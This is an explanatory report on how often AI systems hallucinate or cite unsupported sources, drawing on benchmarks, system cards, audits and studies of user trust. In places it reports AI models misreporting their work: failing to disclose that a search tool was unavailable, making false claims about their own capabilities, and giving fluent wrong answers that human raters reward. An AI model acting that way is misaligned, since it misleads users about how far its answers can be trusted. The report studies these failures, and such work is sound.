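| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers graded right or wrong | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% |
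| Claude Fable 5.1 (older questions) | 67% | 24% | 26% | 73% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (older questions) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (older questions) | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |

Judged by the last column, Claude 4.5 Haiku was by far the most reliable of the four. But more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, about the same share as for GPT-5. Its hallucination rate was low because it declined most of the questions it could not answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model could suit a system with search, where the questions it declines can be looked up. That caution would be little help to someone reading an answer the model gave without search.

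The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned enough to answer one more question in every hundred correctly instead of abstaining. It would still give 12 wrong answers, but out of 20 questions it did not get right instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. This affects Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, which gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to a low hallucination rate. The extra correct answer would lower the model's combined score on these two measures from 10.04 to 10.00 points out of 15.

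For someone reading an answer, the most useful error rate is the share of given answers that are wrong, because it leaves out the questions the model declined to answer. For Fable 5.2 on these questions, that share is about one in eight. For a developer who wants to know whether the model abstains when it lacks the answer, a more useful rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions it did not get right, including those it declined.

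All these rates count answers that disagree with a key, so none of them is exactly a rate of hallucination in this report's sense.

### How Gemini 4 Argon reached 4%

On the new version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% at its high reasoning setting, compared with roughly 57% for Fable 5.2. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the older questions, so Google's models now decline to answer far more often when they lack an answer.

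The leaderboard also limits how accurate Argon can be. Fable 5.2 holds the top three places at different reasoning settings, with net scores of 67, 65 and 64, so Argon's net score cannot be above 64. If $c$ is now its share of correct answers, its wrong answers are 4% of the rest, and therefore

$$c - 0.04(1-c) \le 0.64, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \le 0.654.$$

Allowing for rounding, Argon answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly, at least 12 percentage points below Fable 5.2. It must have declined or only partly answered about a third or more. But it gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share.

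Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, Fable 5.2 scores higher. With a penalty of three points, answering raises the expected score only when a model is more than 75% confident. Fable's score would then fall to 43, and Argon would overtake it if Argon's accuracy were above about 49%. Someone who plans to act on an answer without checking it has good reason to prefer the higher penalty.

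A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it knows little. The third-lowest rate on the new version, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B. If a model answers 5 questions in 100 correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%, it gives 3.8 wrong answers to the other 95, so more than two in five of its answers are wrong.

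### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch post for its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scores 4.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.2%. The benchmark probably measures how often a model makes false claims about its own capabilities, rather than how often its answers are false in general. The table puts it under alignment, and the text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra makes fewer misleading claims about what it can do. The post also says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which fits the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. A chatbot would presumably fail such a test if it promised to send a reminder when it had no means of doing so, but not if it gave the wrong year for a treaty.

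The published numbers also changed during the launch. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post for Fortune. Copies from the early afternoon of September 3 showed 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. By 5:20 p.m., the figures were 2% and 9.4%, which raised the apparent improvement over Sol from about threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI had restored the original figures by the following evening.

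OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test setup, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. An engineer at Snorkel AI said that such late changes are not unusual. But a few points is a large variation when the result is 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that OpenAI's technical documentation does not give the number of test items. If there were 500, a rate of 2% would mean 10 failures and 4.2% would mean 21. Astra did better than Sol in every version of the post, so it is more certain that Astra does better than by how much.

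OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the new models answered anonymised ChatGPT conversations where users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI counted how many responses contained any factual error and how many repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, with the largest improvement at the fastest settings, which use little reasoning.

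OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use, because a model had already made an error in each one. The selection may also favor newer models over older ones, since the set consists of older models' known failures and so leaves out cases that only a newer model would get wrong. The set also excludes errors that users did not notice.

In another test in the system card, OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a search, but made the search tool unavailable, and recorded how often the final message failed to mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. Users may then think an answer is based on a search when the model wrote it without one.

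### The trend, and the difference between claims and answers

OpenAI's models quickly became more accurate in 2025. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported factual errors on prompts from ordinary ChatGPT use, with web browsing switched on. The reasoning model o3 made at least one major incorrect claim in 22.0% of its responses, compared with 4.8% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. Among the models that answer without long reasoning, the share fell from 20.6% for GPT-4o to 11.6% for gpt-5-main. These models are now old, and OpenAI's figures for Astra come from a different set of conversations. The two sets of results therefore cannot be compared directly, though both show fewer errors in the newer model.

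The GPT-5 figures also show why it matters whether researchers count claims or whole answers. In gpt-5-thinking's responses, 4.5% of claims were incorrect, and the average response contained 7.2 correct claims. If the percentage was calculated from the claims in all responses combined, there was about one incorrect claim for every three responses, but only about one response in 21 contained a major error. Most of the incorrect claims must therefore have been minor or have occurred in the same responses.

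Longer answers have more chances to go wrong. If each claim had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with one claim would contain an error 1% of the time, an answer with eight claims 7.7% of the time, and a report with 100 claims 63% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because one misunderstanding can cause several of them, but a long report can contain several mistakes even when the error rate per claim is low.

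In Artificial Analysis's version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, agents produce documents for 120 private tasks, and a panel of three models checks each document against the source files. A document with one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is a reasonable standard for a court filing, where one invented case can bring sanctions, but it is a poor measure of how many sentences in the filing were sound.

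### Right once and right every time

Most of these tests, including the one run by Artificial Analysis, ask each model each question once. Jackson and colleagues justified this by repeating the original test ten times for a sample of models and finding that the net scores hardly changed. However, a model's net score can stay about the same even if it gets different questions right each time.

Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try, and a stricter test repeats each question five times and counts it only if every answer is right. If the model always fails the same 3% of questions, it scores 97% on both tests. If it instead has a 3% chance of getting any question wrong on each attempt, it scores $0.97^5$, or about 86%, on the stricter test.

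In the second case, the model gets at least one of its five attempts wrong on about 14% of the questions, although it is very likely to get any one of them right on a given try. Seeing a chatbot answer a question correctly is therefore some reason to trust it on a similar one, but the next answer may still be wrong.

### News answers from live assistants

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an audit of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The audit tested the whole products, including their search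 systems and citations, whereas a benchmark usually tests a model through a developer's interface.

The 45% figure includes answers with any significant problem, not only those that were false or contained a hallucination. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. These included missing attributions and citations that did not support the statement, which can occur even when the claim is true. About 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy, and about 14% lacked context that a reader needed. The percentages add up to more than 45% because some answers had more than one kind of problem.

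The accuracy category includes both hallucinated details and outdated facts. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death. This was an outdated fact rather than a hallucination, because it was once true and a model trained before April 2025 would have learned it from many sources. It may also have been a retrieval error, since current news pages had the right answer. The share of answers with hallucinated facts was therefore probably well under half of the headline figure, though the audit does not give it separately.

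Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, more than twice the share for any other assistant, mainly because of poor sourcing. The gap in accuracy alone was smaller.

The audit has an advantage over automated benchmarks because its graders were journalists who knew the stories and the languages. But they worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants draw on, and which have an interest in how AI companies use it. The audit's age is a more serious limitation. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after the broadcasters collected the answers, and every company in the audit has replaced its models since. The 45% figure is therefore good evidence about free assistants in mid-2025 but weak evidence about the rate at the end of 2026.

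### Health scores and error rates

Published scores for health answers also count false statements and missing information together. HealthBench, an OpenAI test, uses a model to grade answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. A companion test, HealthBench Professional, covers questions from clinicians. In the system card, Astra scores 64.7 out of 100 on the companion test and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.5.

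An answer can miss points by leaving out useful information even if every sentence in it is true, so Astra's score of 64.7 does not mean that 35.3% of its answers were wrong. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Without that adjustment, Astra's score is 68.2. OpenAI also revised Astra's published score on September 22 after finding that it had configured the test incorrectly.

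The size of the improvement depends on the version of the test. On HealthBench Consensus, Astra and Sol both score 95.5. OpenAI considers the older HealthBench tests close to the point where grading noise hides real differences, and recommends the professional version for comparing the best models. Neither score measures how often the advice contains a dangerous mistake, which is the practical question for a patient.

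### From hard questions to everyday ones

An error rate depends on the questions as well as the model. Jackson and colleagues caution that their classification of models as more or less reliable may not hold for easier or harder questions. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed.

Suppose a person's questions fall into several groups. Let $w_k$ be the share of questions in group $k$, and $e_k$ the model's error rate on that group. The overall error rate is

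$$e = \sum_k w_k e_k.$$

A test of specialist questions estimates the error rate for those questions only. Fable 5.2's error rate on specialist questions was 13%. If its error rate on common questions were 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, someone whose questions were 2% specialist would get wrong answers to about 1.2% of all their questions. A lawyer using the same model, half of whose questions were specialist, would get wrong answers to 7%.

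People's own experience can mislead them for the same reason. Someone who tests a chatbot on familiar subjects will tend to ask about facts that many documents repeat, which models seldom get wrong. If the answers are right, the person may trust the chatbot on an obscure subject, where errors are more common and harder to notice.

Everyday use differs from the benchmark in other ways, some of which may raise the rate and others lower it. Search can supply facts the model lacks, which should lower the rate on many specialist questions, but it also introduces retrieval errors. Users seldom tell a chatbot that abstaining is better than being wrong, as the AA-Omniscience instructions do. Such instructions can have a large effect, as GPT-5-mini's change of behaviour on SimpleQA showed. Everyday questions may also be vague, rest on a false assumption or concern something that happened that morning,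 difficulties that a test with one short, exact answer per question avoids.

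## Whether the cited sources support the answer

A generated answer may cite a work that does not exist (an invented reference), which a quick search will usually expose. It may also cite a real source that does not support its claim (an unsupported citation), which looks sound until someone reads the source. Fan and colleagues give an example of an unsupported citation in which the claim that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge" cited the right paper with the right details. But that paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

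### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is the source of the usual measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of the answer's citations that support the statements they accompany. The researchers treat each sentence as one statement and expect a source for every sentence about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

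Recall is a simple count, but precision needs a rule for citations that support only part of a sentence. Such a citation counts if all the sentence's citations together support the whole of it and no single one does so alone. If $T_{fs}$ is the number of citations that give full support, $T_{ps}$ the number of partial ones that count under this rule, and $N$ the number of all citations in the answer, then

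$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}.$$

Take an imaginary four-sentence answer about Claude Shannon that cites three web pages, A, B and C.

| Sentence and its citations | What the pages contain | Sentence fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon was born in Petoskey, Michigan, in 1916. (A) | A gives the place and the year | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| He studied at the University of Michigan and at MIT. (A, B) | A mentions only Michigan, B only MIT | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
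| He published "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" in 1948. (C) | C describes only his master's thesis | No | 0 of 1 |
| He died in 2001. (no citation) | | No | none |

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations count toward precision, which is therefore 75%. Deleting the citation to page C would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%. Citing every page on the internet after every sentence would give high recall and almost no precision. All four sentences are true, but that affects neither score.

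In 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four products, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Human annotators found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. One answer claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken "the first direct image of an exoplanet", but it cited a page on which NASA reported instead that researchers had used Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time.

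Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less precise citations (correlation −0.96). The researchers suggest that some systems copied or closely paraphrased their sources. Copied text usually matches the page it came from, but it may not answer the question. The correlation presumably compares averages for the four products, so it is weak evidence about other systems. The products are more than three years old, and the study is now useful mainly for its definitions.

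### A benchmark that opens the cited documents

In February 2026, Fan and colleagues published HALLUHARD, a benchmark that tests each citation on both questions by fetching the cited document. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools. The research questions draw on papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000.

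Each conversation has three turns. The model under test answers an opening question. After each of its first two answers, a second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question, which the first model answers with the whole conversation in its context. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources within the text.

A set of programs built around GPT-5-mini then checks the answers. It extracts individual claims with their citations and searches the web for each cited work, in up to five rounds. It can open full texts, including PDFs, whereas an older method relied on search-engine snippets and could miss evidence deep in a paper. It checks whether the reference exists and matches the details given, and then whether the text fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. To limit costs, the researchers ran 100 of the 250 questions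 in each of these three fields and judged up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model and field.

Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge instead looks for packages, functions and installation commands that do not exist. For example, an answer might use "read_jsonl" from pandas, a popular Python library that has no such function. The judge fails the whole response for one such mistake.

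These are the percentages for the two models tested with and without web search:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases (claims) | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions (claims) | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines (claims) | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming (responses) | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
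| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search helped a lot on research and medicine. On legal cases, it helped Opus 4.5 less, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it. The averages combine a share of claims with a share of whole programming responses, which makes GPT-5.2's citations look better than they otherwise would. Without programming, GPT-5.2's average with search is 45.7%, compared with 30.6% for Opus 4.5.

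A language model judging other language models will make mistakes, so the researchers compared the judge's decisions with those of two postgraduate students. The students spent about ten hours reading the papers behind ten research answers, which contained more than 120 claims. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the decisions about content, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. Most disputes about content concerned how closely a paraphrase must follow its source. In one, the answer attributed some sample questions for physics teachers to a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck. The judge rejected the claim because the questions were not in the book. OpenAI's search-based judge accepted them as illustrations of her ideas, and the students agreed with it. The judge was also sometimes too lenient, so its mistakes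 did not all inflate the rate of unsupported claims.

The two models date from late 2025, and their developers have since replaced both. Current models probably do better, since the average rate without reasoning or search fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, released four months later. The benchmark's questions are also hard by design, so the rates do not describe everyday use. By contrast, GPT-5 with reasoning and search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. Giving a short correct answer is evidently much easier for these systems than writing several paragraphs in which every cited work supports the claim beside it.

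### Invented and misreported papers

For research questions, where most citations are to scholarly work, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. With search, 7.0% of Opus 4.5's claims had a failed reference and 29.5% had unsupported content. These figures overlap because the judge also fails the content whenever it cannot match the reference. Subtracting the claims with failed references from all failed claims leaves those that cite a real, correctly described work that does not support them.

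| Model | Reference failed | Reference sound, claim unsupported | All failed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Without search, more than a quarter of GPT-5.2's claims and more than a third of Opus 4.5's had a reference that failed the check. Search removed most of these failures. It did much less to reduce misreporting, and the share of GPT-5.2's claims that misreported a paper stayed almost the same. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of search, because many claims that would have had a bad reference without it now had a sound one and could fail only on content. Still, nearly nine in ten of GPT-5.2's remaining failures cited a real work with the correct details but misreported its content.

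According to the researchers, this happens because paper titles appear in many places online, while detailed findings often appear only in the full text. Much of that text is in PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they retrieved. Opus 4.5 cited many more encyclopedic sources and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which probably accounts for much of the gap between them. If so, GPT-5.2 did worse partly because it cited sources that scholars would usually consider better.

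The judge fails references to real works, as well as invented ones, if any detail in the citation is wrong. It rejected a real physics-education article because the citation gave its last page as 644 instead of 645, although a human checker accepted it. It also rejected a real federal appeals court decision because its searches could not confirm the volume and page. The 7.0% for Opus 4.5 is therefore better read as an upper limit on the rate of invented references than as an estimate of it.

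A separate experiment tested how models respond when a user already has a title. Researchers wrote 350 short questions, some of which asked for the authors, journal or year of a research paper that was either fictional or real but cited fewer than 50 times. The models declined to answer more often when the paper was fictional and struggled more with the real, obscure ones. The researchers suspect that a little-cited paper appears just often enough in the training data to make a model guess, much as a familiar name can suppress a refusal. A model that correctly rejects a made-up title may therefore still give the wrong authors for a real paper, especially in a narrow field where few colleagues would notice the error.

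### Errors that return later in a conversation

The hallucination rate on legal, research and medical questions rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes. An incorrect reference in the first reply stays in the model's context and makes the model more likely to repeat it in the second.

On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 incorrect references in later turns, or about 20%. With reasoning it repeated 19 of 152, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. The models did not repeat most of their incorrect references, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. A model can also build on an earlier mistake without repeating the citation. Another possible cause is that follow-up questions tend to ask for more specific information, which fewer documents contain.

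Hallucinations do not always become more common as a conversation gets longer. In programming conversations, the rate fell in later turns because users moved from asking for a whole program to asking about one function or one slow query, which left fewer details for the model to make up.

When the same reference appears in two replies from one conversation, the second does not confirm the first. Asking again in a new conversation removes the earlier reply from the context, but the model may still make the same mistake because of its training.

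### Google's AI Overviews

HALLUHARD tests models through developers' interfaces and instructs them to cite sources. Oumi, a company that provides tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews, which people use every day. At the request of the *New York Times*, it entered questions from SimpleQA into Google, recorded the overviews, and collected the passages they linked to. GPT-5 judged whether each overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the passages supported each claim. Oumi ran the test in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in early 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

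About 91% of the Gemini 3 overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the cited passages. The passages supported 67% of individual claims. Sourcing was also the most common problem in the European broadcasters' 2025 audit of news answers, which used a different method.

The analysis for the *Times* covered 4,326 searches and found that accuracy had risen from 85% to 91% between the two rounds. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. In every 100 overviews, that works out roughly as follows:

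| | Gemini 2, late 2025 | Gemini 3, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54 | 40 |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31 | 51 |
| Not correct | 15 | 9 |

The new model gave six fewer wrong answers in every 100, but a reader could fully confirm about 14 fewer answers from the linked passages. The last column shows 40 rather than Oumi's 39%, probably because of rounding.

A Google spokesperson told the newspaper that SimpleQA does not represent what people search for and that its answer key contains mistakes. Google prefers its own set, which keeps about a quarter of SimpleQA's questions and has fact-checked answers. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other.

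The objection about everyday searches is fair, because OpenAI built SimpleQA from challenging questions. Neither the 9% of wrong answers nor the 33% of unsupported claims is an estimate for ordinary use. Mistakes in the answer key could also account for up to a third of the 9%, since Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. But they cannot explain why a third of the claims lacked support, because the check for support compares an overview with its links and never uses the key. The comparison between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 also used the same questions for both, so neither objection readily explains why accuracy and support diverged.

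Oumi's method has other limits, some of which could make the overviews look worse than they are. Oumi kept only overviews whose links all led to specific passages it could locate, and it compared the claims with those passages, the page titles and the web addresses. Evidence elsewhere on a linked page did not count, so the birthplace in Anthropic's sample answer about Shannon would have failed the test. The 67% may therefore understate what a reader could confirm by reading whole pages.

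Outsiders also cannot see everything that Google gives the model. Gemini may have used a page that the overview does not link to, so a claim may have a source that the reader has no way to find. Oumi also has a commercial interest in hallucination detection and used its own detector. It reports that a manual check of the detector on 25 accurate overviews found no false positives and about 3% false negatives, but that is a small sample for a result about thousands of searches.

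### How accuracy can rise while support falls

Oumi scored accuracy only on the answer to the question asked, but it scored support on every claim in the overview. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the overview gives the right year and adds the length of the span. If no linked passage gives the length, the overview counts as accurate but not fully supported.

A model that adds more background can therefore give fewer fully supported answers, even if each claim is as likely to be supported as before. As with errors, the risk grows with length. If each claim had a 67% chance of being supported, three independent claims would all be supported only 30% of the time. This would help to explain Oumi's result if Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews than Gemini 2.

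A better model also depends less on its documents. It may take the year the bridge opened from its training data and link to a page about the bridge that does not mention the year. The year is true, but the reader cannot confirm it from the link. Similarly, Joren and colleagues found that models sometimes answered correctly when their documents lacked the necessary information. Oumi counts true claims that the linked source does not support as hallucinations, so its figure of one third includes an unknown number of true statements.

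HALLUHARD's results count against Oumi's suggestion that models may hallucinate more when they reason before answering, at least as a general rule. Reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2, and it made no real difference for DeepSeek's model. But those tests ran without search, so they do not rule out an effect that appears only when a reasoning model writes from retrieved pages.

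An answer can also match its cited source and still be wrong, as with Google's advice to put glue on pizza. Training a model only to match the pages it links to could make its answers easier to check without making them true more often, while training it only for correct answers could improve accuracy but leave the answers just as hard to check.

### What an unopened citation tells a reader

A link shows which page the system attached to a claim and usually who published it, so a reader can notice when the source for a medical claim is a shop selling supplements. When search is on, the cited work also very probably exists, since only 6% to 7% of research claims in HALLUHARD had a failed reference, and some of those were real works cited with a wrong detail.

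But the existence of a source is weak evidence that it supports the claim. Among the research claims whose references passed the check, the source did not fully support 24% of Opus 4.5's claims and 49% of GPT-5.2's, even with search. Someone who only looked up each title in a library catalogue would have accepted all of these claims. The rates come from difficult questions and models about a year old, so they don't apply directly to current chatbots.

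The number of citations is not much help either. On legal questions, Opus 4.5 cited 734 different references at its low reasoning setting and 1,073 at its high one, but the share of hallucinated claims fell only from 46.2% to 44.8%. Liu and colleagues point out that a citation's position can also be ambiguous, since one placed after two statements might be meant to support both or only the last. A missing citation does not make a claim false, as the sentence about Shannon's death illustrates.

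Opening a cited source shows whether it says what the answer claims. In the Shannon example, a reader who opens page C will find within a minute that it describes his master's thesis and does not mention the 1948 paper. The date in the answer is right, but the reader would need another source to confirm it.

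## How people judge and check generated answers

A reader who opens a cited page can discover within a minute that it doesn't support the claim. The economic consulting firm Analysis Group (2026) describes a review article by Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey that distinguishes skepticism, verification and reliance, which researchers often conflate. Skepticism is recognising that a response is wrong or may need checking, verification is using one or more sources to check it, and reliance is using the response in a decision. A person can doubt an answer and still act on it because checking takes too long, so an experiment that measures only trust cannot show how many people would have checked.

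### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how skeptical 301 American adults were of AI answers. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 had answered the multiple-choice questions, which went up to professional exam level, and GPT-4o mini had answered the trivia questions. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of all the questions correctly.

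The researchers measured discrimination with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimated chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect judgement 100%. The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 59% and 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which users do not see, scored between 75% and 78%. The explanations therefore gave readers little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

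Judgment that scores 59% is not much help in deciding which answers to check. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and a reader has time to check 30, choosing at random would catch three of the wrong ones on average. A reader who judged as well as these participants and checked the 30 least convincing answers would catch about four, assuming the estimates for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Choosing by the models' internal probabilities would catch six or seven.

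Steyvers and colleagues also measured how far the estimates were from the truth overall. They sorted $N$ estimates into $M$ bands and compared the average confidence in each band $B_m$ with the share of answers that were right:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

If a person rates 20 answers as 90% likely to be right and another 20 as 60% likely, and half of each group are right, the calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1$, or 25 percentage points. Someone who rated every answer at 60% when 60% were right would have no calibration error, but their ratings wouldn't help identify the wrong answers. The participants had trouble both with calibration and with telling right answers from wrong ones. Their calibration error was much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions it came mainly from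 believing the models too often.

On those multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. Their accuracy was close to the model's, at 51% against GPT-3.5's 52% and 45% against PaLM 2's 47%. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge and had only the model's explanation to add to what they knew, so doubting an answer did not help them find a better one.

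People notice some errors. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people judge answers that were genuine or contained a minor or major hallucination. On average, participants rated genuine answers most truthful, followed by those with minor hallucinations and then those with major ones. Small errors are therefore harder to spot, and they may make up a larger share of newer models' errors. The models in the Steyvers experiments are all several years old, so the exact scores may not apply to current models.

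### Fluency, conversation and length

Style can make up for inaccuracy when people rate answers. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a page about the Dutch university's AI research, reports an experiment in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Users may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed some but liked the fluent writing enough to offset them. Either way, this is a problem for developers who use human ratings in post-training, because a model could earn the same reward for better prose as for better facts.

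Participants also found incorrect information more credible when a chatbot was highly conversational, in an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each chose a prompt from a list and received an incorrect reply. One reply claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

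Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people normally expect machines to lack human intuition, and that a personable chatbot weakens this expectation. Sundar adds that a reply to a person's exact question seems tailored to them. Every reply in the experiment contained false information, so the results show that a conversational manner makes people believe false answers more. They cannot show whether it also makes people worse at telling false answers from true ones, because it might make people believe true answers more as well.

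In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write a long explanation, a short one, or only the answer with a statement of how sure the model was. For the trivia questions, the median lengths were 95, 24 and about 9 words. Participants were more confident in longer responses, but the extra words did not help them distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. This discrimination averaged 54% with long explanations and 57% with the shortest responses, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference.

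An explanation can be poor evidence, as one of the physics questions shows. A moving cart hits a stationary cart and sticks to it, and the task is to choose what the two carts now have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it justified the uncertain tone by suggesting that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible when they are stuck together. Someone who needed to ask the question might not know enough physics to see the mistake.

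### What a hedge does

Readers respond strongly when a model expresses doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives the share of people who relied on an answer after each of many opening phrases. These are some of them:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
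| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase received about 25 judgements. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would then be only four judgements, too few to show that people treat the phrases differently. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

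The wording of a hedge may also affect how much people rely on an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Readers may take the first-person phrase as a comment on that particular answer and the impersonal one as a routine disclaimer.

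This sensitivity helps only if the hedges appear in the right places, and *Wrong with Confidence* shows that they often do not. To estimate the effect of better placement, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" at low probabilities and "I am sure" at high ones. In these cases, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, so they still needed another source to replace an answer they doubted.

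A model's stated confidence can also make matters worse. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions and stated their confidence before and after seeing a language model's answer. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw the model's stated confidence.

| What people saw | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence, before and after | Excess confidence, before and after |
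|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% | 3.7 points, 8.7 points |
| The answer and the model's confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% | 6.1 points, 14.6 points |

The model's answers raised people's accuracy by 6.0 points in one group and 7.5 in the other. But their confidence rose by 11.0 and 16.0 points, so the amount by which confidence exceeded accuracy more than doubled in both groups. This overconfidence grew more when people saw the model's confidence, probably because that confidence was itself too high, as the paper's title indicates. Steyvers and colleagues had instead matched the wording to internal probabilities, which were a better guide.

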